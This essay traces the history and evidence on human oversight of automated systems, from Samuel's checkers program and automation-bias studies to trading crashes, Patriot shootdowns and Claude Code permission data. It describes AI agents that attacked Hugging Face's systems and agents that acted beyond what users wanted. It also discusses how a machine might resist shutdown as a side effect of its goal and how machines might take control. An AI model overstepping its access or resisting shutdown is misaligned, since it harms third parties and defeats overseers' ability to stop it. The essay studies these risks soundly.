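Samuel gave his checkers program a list of features that *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes as "redundant and incomplete", with their correct signs and relative weights "unknown and unspecified". So he did not tell the program how much a feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad for the player. The program worked this out from play, and after 8 or 10 hours of machine time it could play a better game than he could.

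Samuel specified the rules of checkers, the learning procedures and what he called a sense of direction. An earlier version of his program had played the middle of the game poorly because it could not find the fastest way to win. According to an annotated edition of Samuel's paper, he fixed this by slightly reducing the value of a position for every move that separated it from the present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a win counts 100, a loss counts −100, and each move of delay brings the score 1 closer to zero. A win three moves away then scores 97 and a win five moves away scores 95, so the program takes the quicker one. Losses at the same distances score −97 and −95, so it takes the slower one. Delaying defeat is a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, because it follows from a rule he wrote, though a spectator might mistake it for stubbornness.

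His description of the program is therefore defensible, but only because "derived" includes what the program learned, which was most of what made it good at checkers. He specified an aim and a way of learning, and the program worked out the policy. Similarly, a theorem in geometry follows entirely from the axioms, yet it can astonish someone who has known them for years.

People had argued about this since 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he had not worked out in enough detail what they would do. His surprise showed that a person can write the instructions and still not know the result, though it did not prove that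 the machines were creative.

By 1964, Burck reports, Samuel's checkers program was consistently beating him, though Wiener wrote in the same year that Samuel had learned to win again. Samuel attributed the program's success to memory, accuracy and speed, which let it make in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He meant to show that winning at checkers did not make the machine categorically superior to people. But if a person needs years to follow the analysis, they cannot check it before the machine moves, as Wiener argued.

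Even a poor move could escape notice for a long time. In the early 1960s the program beat a human opponent named Nealey in a game that became famous. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* analyzes the game using Chinook, a much stronger checkers program of the 1990s, and shows that one apparent masterstroke was a terrible blunder that would have allowed Nealey to draw. Nealey missed his chance, and nobody had pointed out the blunder in print before, even though the rules were simple, the moves were on record and commentators had plenty of time. This is a single game, and the program was only a better-than-average player, but sound criticism of the move clearly came decades too late to make any difference.

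### Having a will and being under control

Samuel conflated the claim that a machine has no will of its own with the claim that its maker can foresee what it will do and stop it in time. Wiener had warned against inferring control from the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in. Samuel defended that idea but assumed, without arguing for it, that makers had control.

Only the claim about foreseeing and stopping a machine's actions is relevant to oversight. A lorry rolling downhill without a driver has no will, but it is still out of control. A guide dog presumably does have a will, yet its owner can rely on it because it behaves predictably and stops when told. An overseer needs to know when to act and whether acting will work, and can't learn either from the fact that a machine has no will.

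A machine can resist correction without having a will, as the autopilot does when it trims against a pilot's push. Samuel's own category of subsidiary intentions allows for a more serious case. If a programmer gives a machine a goal that it can reach only while it is running, then staying switched on may follow from that goal, just as putting off defeat followed from the sense of direction. Whether any machine behaves this way has to be tested by experiment, and later sections cover the tests on present AI systems.

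Wiener had once agreed with Samuel on the question of the machine's will. In the 1952 essay he wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." Samuel quoted the sentence in 1981, and in one draft he called the conclusion still valid. The conclusion is hardly reassuring, because a machine that faithfully carries out a stupid instruction at high speed poses the same problem as the bottle factory. Its owner needs a way to find out and stop it.

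The psychologist Ulric Neisser also started from Samuel's premise that machines do only what their instructions provide for, but he drew a more worried conclusion. He told *Fortune* that a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, whereas a computer can be relied on only in situations its programmer anticipated. He thought this difference did not matter for technical work with simple standards of success but was extremely important for social, military or moral decisions. So if Samuel's premise is right, it is itself a reason to keep a person nearby.

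Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory human will does not settle the matter either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading artificial intelligence researchers of the time, held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward. They could comfortably accept that human will is an illusion. The operator of a machine has the same problem whoever is right about this philosophical question.

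Burck made a more practical case for confidence. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that people would use computers to escape responsibility, and that military systems might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Burck replied that the warnings were one-sided and rested on supposition. He wrote that experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that most computers belonged to businesses, where a company that surrendered its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. He was right that the evidence was thin. But a company loses ground to competitors only after it has made a mistake, so competition offers little protection when the first mistake could be a missile launch.

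### Turing's off switch and Good's condition

Turing had considered a direct form of control nine years before Samuel's reply. In his BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) mainly defended the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains, but he also considered what would follow if machines came to think better than people. He thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity as a species should feel greatly humbled.

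The remark supports Samuel less than it may seem to, because Turing offered the off switch as a supposition, to make a point about human pride. Using the switch at "strategic" moments also requires knowing which moments those are, and Wiener's operator doesn't know. Turing was less comfortable in another radio talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and concluded that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control".

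I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the idea further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good began by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and defined it as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

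Good's argument conflicts with Samuel's rule that the maker must always understand more than the machine. Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger one. Ordinary teaching is similar, since Isaac Newton's teachers did not have to be as clever as he was. Good expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuits that his theory would only partly explain, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use. If a machine can learn what its makers do not know, their understanding may not keep pace with its abilities, and Samuel loses his main reason for expecting that their control will.

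Samuel thought machines were docile by nature. Good made docility a condition that might not hold, and he did not say how to meet it. The condition is also close to circular, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, but can safely follow its advice only if they already have good reason to trust it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had relied instead on the machine's purpose. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is Wiener's demand for the right purpose, with higher stakes. By 1970 Good was proposing an association to deal with the dangers.

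Late in life, Good gave up that hope. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers. In it, Good recalled his opening sentence about human survival and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He gave little argument, and a change of heart is not evidence, but he did say that competition between nations would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Burck, by contrast, had trusted competition to stop companies handing their judgement to machines.

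## How well do people supervise automatic systems?

Samuel and Turing assumed that someone would be at the switch, awake and able to judge when to use it. Psychologists had begun to test that assumption before Wiener published his warning. Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person runs the outer control loop around an automatic system, as a pilot does with an autopilot. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs in which operators have very high levels of responsibility "and very little to do".

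### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways to control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Without a cable, signals have to travel through water as sound, at about 1.5 kilometres a second. An operator with a vehicle 3 kilometres down therefore waits about four seconds to learn the result of each movement, so it makes sense to hand short stretches of work to an onboard computer.

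How much to hand over is a matter of degree, and Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job of deciding. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act, acts, and decides whether to tell anyone. The levels in between include these:

- **Level 3:** the computer suggests an action, which the person need not follow.
- **Level 5:** the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
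- **Level 6:** the computer chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
- **Level 7:** the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.

Level 5 keeps a person in the loop, so the machine acts only if the person approves, while level 6 puts the person on the loop, so the machine acts unless the person stops it. Level 6 also assumes the person has "plenty of time" to step in, which isn't the case with fast machines (discussed in the next section).

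The scale gave designers a common vocabulary that engineers still use. Its weakness is that it describes only the division of work, so a reader could easily assume that the person is equally alert and skilled at every level and has less to do at the higher ones.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation also changes the operator. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stood by in case something went wrong.

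She began with designers, who may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. But designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers also leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, which can result in an arbitrary collection of duties that nobody has planned as a job. One of these duties is to take over when something has gone wrong, when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

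Automation also deprives operators of practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments. A beginner overshoots and swings around the target, like Wiener's over-amplified cart. Since physical skills fade without use, a former expert who has spent years watching may now perform like a beginner. He also has trouble interpreting the results of his actions, because an abnormal reading may come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it. She noted a concern that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, which the next generation would never acquire.

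A person who takes over suddenly also lacks a sense of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone responding to an alarm has to act before they have had time to do the same.

Operators must also monitor the automatic system, but Bainbridge thought it impossible for anyone to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed to detect faults, and somebody must still notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people, an operator cannot check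 its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Wiener had said that sound criticism of a fast machine may come too late, and Bainbridge found the same difficulty in an ordinary control room.

Her last irony, which follows from all the others, is that the systems that least often need human help may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get so little experience at work. The paper argues its case with few measurements of its own, and some of its claims went beyond the evidence available at the time. Later experiments have tested several of these claims.

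### Vigilance

The half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whom the Royal Air Force had asked to find out why radar operators missed targets. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly.

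This result is milder than Bainbridge's "impossible", since Mackworth's volunteers got worse at the task but still caught most of the signals. However, they knew that signals would come, and several came every half hour. The supervisor of a reliable machine may wait for months, which is hard to reproduce in an experiment, so the laboratory figure probably understates the problem in a quiet control room.

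### Automation bias

In vigilance research, people had only a display to watch. Most supervisors also have a machine that tells them when something needs attention, and the machine introduces its own errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, without adequate checking. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in an experiment published in 1999.

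Researchers gave 80 students a simple flight simulation with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had only the instruments, and the other half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They told this second group that the instruments were always right but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others.

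Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives results that match the published ones. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3 per cent, while students with it missed 2.44, or 41 per cent. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, about 65 per cent, even though they had the correct reading in front of them. Aviation Today (2000) presented the experiment to the industry as a warning about cockpit design.

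Yet the group with the aid did better over the whole task, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. The aid helped on ordinary events by more than it hurt on the twelve it got wrong, so whether to use one depends on how much harm its errors would do. The students' supervision added little, since a person who always followed the aid would have scored 88. They corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors but responded wrongly to about five events it had right.

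On average, the students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for following wrong instructions. This fits Wiener's suspicion that people like to hand responsibility to a device, but we cannot tell from a questionnaire of 39 students whether the feeling or the errors came first.

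Professionals also rely too much on automatic systems. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, Aviation Today reports, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. The same pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some pilots who flew with computer displays "remembered" expected signs that had not been there. An overseer's claim to have checked is therefore weak evidence that they did.

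### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's claim about fading skill is harder to test, because researchers need to see experts work without the machine after they have grown used to it. Four Polish clinics provided such a case at the end of 2021, when they introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system was then on or off depending on the day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

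Nineteen doctors performed the colonoscopies. Each had done more than 2,000 before, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect might be small or very large. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

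The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that some confounding probably remains after the adjustment. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

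The decline may also not be "deskilling", since it appeared within three months in people with decades of practice. They may have kept the skill but searched less actively. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when the AI was marking polyps. The distinction affects the remedy, because practice restores a lost skill but may do little to change a new habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps.

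AI assistance still raises detection while it is on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A clinic that always uses the system may gain overall even if Budzyń and colleagues are right. But if they are, its doctors would do worse when the system breaks down and would be less able to notice what it has missed.

### Two accidents

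On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, while the captain was resting. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the Airbus climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

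The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the crew never identified the stall. The false speed readings had lasted less than a minute, and the controls worked. The pilots therefore had the means to act and, at the start, enough time, since they needed to do little more than hold the aircraft steady. They lacked competence in this task, a problem Bainbridge's paper had described. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The pilots also received misleading information. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and it came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action set off the alarm.

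The Uber crash in Tempe, which killed Elaine Herzberg, shows a different failure. The safety driver only had to watch the road and brake, which takes no rare skill. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed what drivers were doing, though it had the means to.

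Of the five conditions, willingness failed most plainly in Tempe. But Uber had given one person a task that Mackworth's volunteers could not sustain at full accuracy for an hour, and did not check whether she was doing it. The car gave her little help. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to be off whenever the test system was driving.

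### People who supervise AI agents

A user of an AI agent has an easier job than a safety driver in one respect, because the agent can stop and wait for an answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published data on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

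Users of Claude Code approve nearly all the commands it asks to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 per cent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so neither figure proves carelessness. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. They may read plans more closely, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

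Many people also stop approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder stressed instead that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

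The interruptions are not enough to judge whether these users are watching well, because they do not show how many harmful actions went unnoticed. When Anthropic had its model sort the interruptions by reason, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of this is ordinary steering, which is valuable in the way Wiener described. On the company's wider service for developers, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks and 67 per cent in the most complex, where errors are presumably harder to spot.

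Anthropic's August article describes a direct test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

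The decline looks like the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues described, but fatigue is the smaller part of the result, since five in six testers approved the command even when they were freshest. They were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may well be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the requests were in plain sight and waited for an answer, and 13.6 per cent is too far below adequate oversight for these doubts to explain the difference.

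### What helps

Training is the usual answer to automation bias, and it has some support. Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, and varied their instructions. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with the ordinary training. But the training did not help students catch events that the aid failed to announce, and telling them that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this evidence suggests that awareness will solve only part of the problem.

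Operators can also be trained through practice. Bainbridge advised letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was not possible, using simulators. After the Air France 447 accident, the BEA also called for regular exercises in manual flying, including stalls at high altitude. The case for such practice comes more from how skills fade and what the accident exposed than from trials of whether it prevents accidents. As Bainbridge pointed out, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so the exercises have to teach general ways of solving problems.

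Small additions to a display do not seem to help much. In Skitka's second experiment, half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and it made no difference. Bainbridge wanted deeper changes. She said automatic systems should fail obviously, and the stall warning on Flight 447 is a good argument for this. She also said displays should show the values a process ought to have. Where a person must check a computer's decisions, she wanted the computer to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

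Good laboratory evidence supports rotating people whose only task is to watch. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest kept up their accuracy. Rotation suits a radar screen better than a chemical plant, where each person taking over needs time to learn what the process is doing. Adding a second person to watch at the same time is less promising than it sounds. Skitka's pairs made as many errors as students working alone, although the second student also had multiplication problems to do, as a real co-pilot has other duties. An employer also cannot easily make people feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

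The remaining option is to give people fewer, better alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a setting in which a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The agent then tries a safer approach, and the system asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it had let through. This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, though the figures come from the developer and the change consists mostly of taking the decision away from people.

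In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17 per cent, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic called this "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment compared the classifier with people who faced every request, and did not measure how well people judge the few requests that remain once the classifier is in use.

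## What can people do when the machine acts faster than they can?

Even a good alert is useless if it arrives too late. A person can prevent harm only if the time they need to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act is shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until irreversible harm

The time needed to act includes the time the machine takes to respond. Wiener had compared time scales in this way in 1960, though he gave no figures.

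Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice the lorry and press the brake, the car covers 45 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, so the car needs about 109 metres to stop. If the lorry comes into view 120 metres away, the car will stop in time, but if the driver takes one second longer to react, it will hit the lorry at about 16 metres per second even though the brakes work.

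AI agents can take more actions than people have time to review. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Every minute of the agent's work then creates 30 minutes of reviewing, so keeping up would take 30 people working without a break. A single reviewer would fall 58 actions behind every minute, and after an hour would have 29 hours of work left.

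Hiring 30 people clears the backlog, but each verdict still comes half a minute after the action, when the agent has already taken about 30 more. If the agent waits for approval before each step, it slows to two actions a minute, however many reviewers there are.

### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, investigated the crash. According to their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price.

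This rule makes the program sell more when the market is busy, but a busy market doesn't always have plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, can make a market busy by trading the same contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes them trading more than 27,000 contracts this way in about 14 seconds. If such trading raises the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with a 9 per cent target will raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if nobody new wants to buy.

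The E-Mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. At 2:45:28, with offers to buy down to less than 1 per cent of their morning level, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

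Nobody could have worked out in five seconds what was going wrong. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings, partly because their data were neither standardised nor fully automated, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). But a pause can work before anyone understands the problem, so it removes diagnosis, the slowest step, from the left side of the timing condition.

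CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause brought buyers back by giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. It had an interest in praising its own software, but the regulators drew a similar lesson. They wrote, in a passage reprinted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. The timing is strong evidence that the pause caused the recovery, though a single case cannot prove it.

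Many individual shares went on falling after the pause, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51. Far fewer orders were waiting even in the E-Mini after the pause than before the crash, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*.

### Knight Capital

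Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had much more time to react to a fault on 1 August 2012 but still lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had copied new code in the preceding days to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. On the eighth, customers' orders set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split each order into smaller ones, and it no longer stopped when it should because Knight had moved the counter it relied on in 2005 without retesting the function.

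The server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 affected customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and it eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Knight had some warning. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that a huge position was building up. The screen did not show the limits for each account, raised no automatic alarm and became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

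Staff then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too. Staff can easily disconnect a system within forty-five minutes, but diagnosing it may take much longer. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. For example, Knight could have had a rule that staff should disconnect the system as soon as an unexplained position passed a certain size, and look for the cause afterwards.

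### One minute at a Patriot battery

Stopping first is harder to recommend when delay could be fatal. Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

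The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles from all over the world. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes and could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through another battery.

The British inquiry concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if a real missile had been coming, waiting might have got them killed. Either choice could have caused irreversible harm, and the Army had trained the soldiers to react quickly and trust the system.

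The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, thought this training and the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would show its operators about four friendly aircraft as targets alongside the nine real missiles. Even a very accurate system could therefore be wrong in nearly a third of the cases where it recommends firing.

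The automatic system also protected people. The panel counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, argues that these engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to control each step. He blames the design of the automatic mode, which gave operators few chances to influence what the system did.

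After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to create such a point by keeping the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people a second chance to check the target. In early April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. A launcher fired at once, destroying a US Navy F-18 and killing its pilot.

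An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and based on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense (2017), he wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines earlier causes, using the Patriot deaths to show how flaws in procurement and software development contribute to military accidents. The F-18 case supports both accounts, because better training might have reminded the officer which mode the batteries were in, and a better design would have prevented an order to prepare from working as an order to fire.

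### The Hugging Face breach

An overseer can also be too slow because they do not know that their own machine is involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people responsible for the two companies' systems learned what had happened in stages:

- **11–13 July:** the agents carried out the attack.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had contained the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the incident but had not yet connected it with its own agents.
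- **19 July:** OpenAI found an attack on its own internal systems and began to revoke the affected credentials.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help in revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that they no longer worked, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

The last two entries come from OpenAI's timeline, which Willison (2026) summarises in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging*. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the agents seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

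OpenAI therefore did not trace the attack to its own agents until nine days after it began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face could defend its systems without knowing who was attacking, but it could not switch off the agents. OpenAI could have done so but, like Wiener's bottle manufacturer, learned too late that it needed to. The attack lasted days, so a person with the right information would have had time to intervene without unusually quick reactions.

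### Slowing the machine down

The most direct response is to slow the machine down so that people have more time. Halving the speed of the car in the earlier example, to 15 metres per second, cuts its stopping distance from 109 metres to about 39, because the distance it covers while the driver reacts falls by half and the braking distance falls by three quarters.

Slowing a machine down so that people can step in sacrifices speed, which is often the reason for using the machine. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too sharply, limits this loss by slowing the market only in an emergency. After the Flash Crash, Compliance Week reports, the SEC sought comments on rules to pause trading in certain shares whose price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought that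 CME's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

Competition makes it costly for one firm to slow down alone. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders often buy the last contracts available at the best price just before the price rises. If 100 E-Mini contracts remain at that price and a fast firm takes them all, a slower firm that wanted them must pay at least one price step more, which is $12.50 a contract or $1,250 in total. The slower firm bears this loss alone, while the whole market shares any safety gained from its caution. Each firm therefore has a reason to stay fast, even if all of them would prefer a slower market.

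An exchange can solve this problem by stopping all traders at once. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. They prefer this to taxes or fees on fast trading, which they expect firms to pass on to less sophisticated investors. But such a rule binds only those under the rule-maker's authority. CME could halt its own futures but not the shares trading on other exchanges. An army cannot slow the enemy's missiles, and AI companies face a similar problem when they consider pausing the training of their models.

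### Setting limits in advance

People can also decide beforehand what a machine may do, so that nobody has to react in time. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls that block orders above financial limits they have set in advance. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under this rule against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and those it had sold short. If these had built up in that account at an even rate over 45 minutes, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. No person could have responded that quickly, but software that checked each order against the limit could have.

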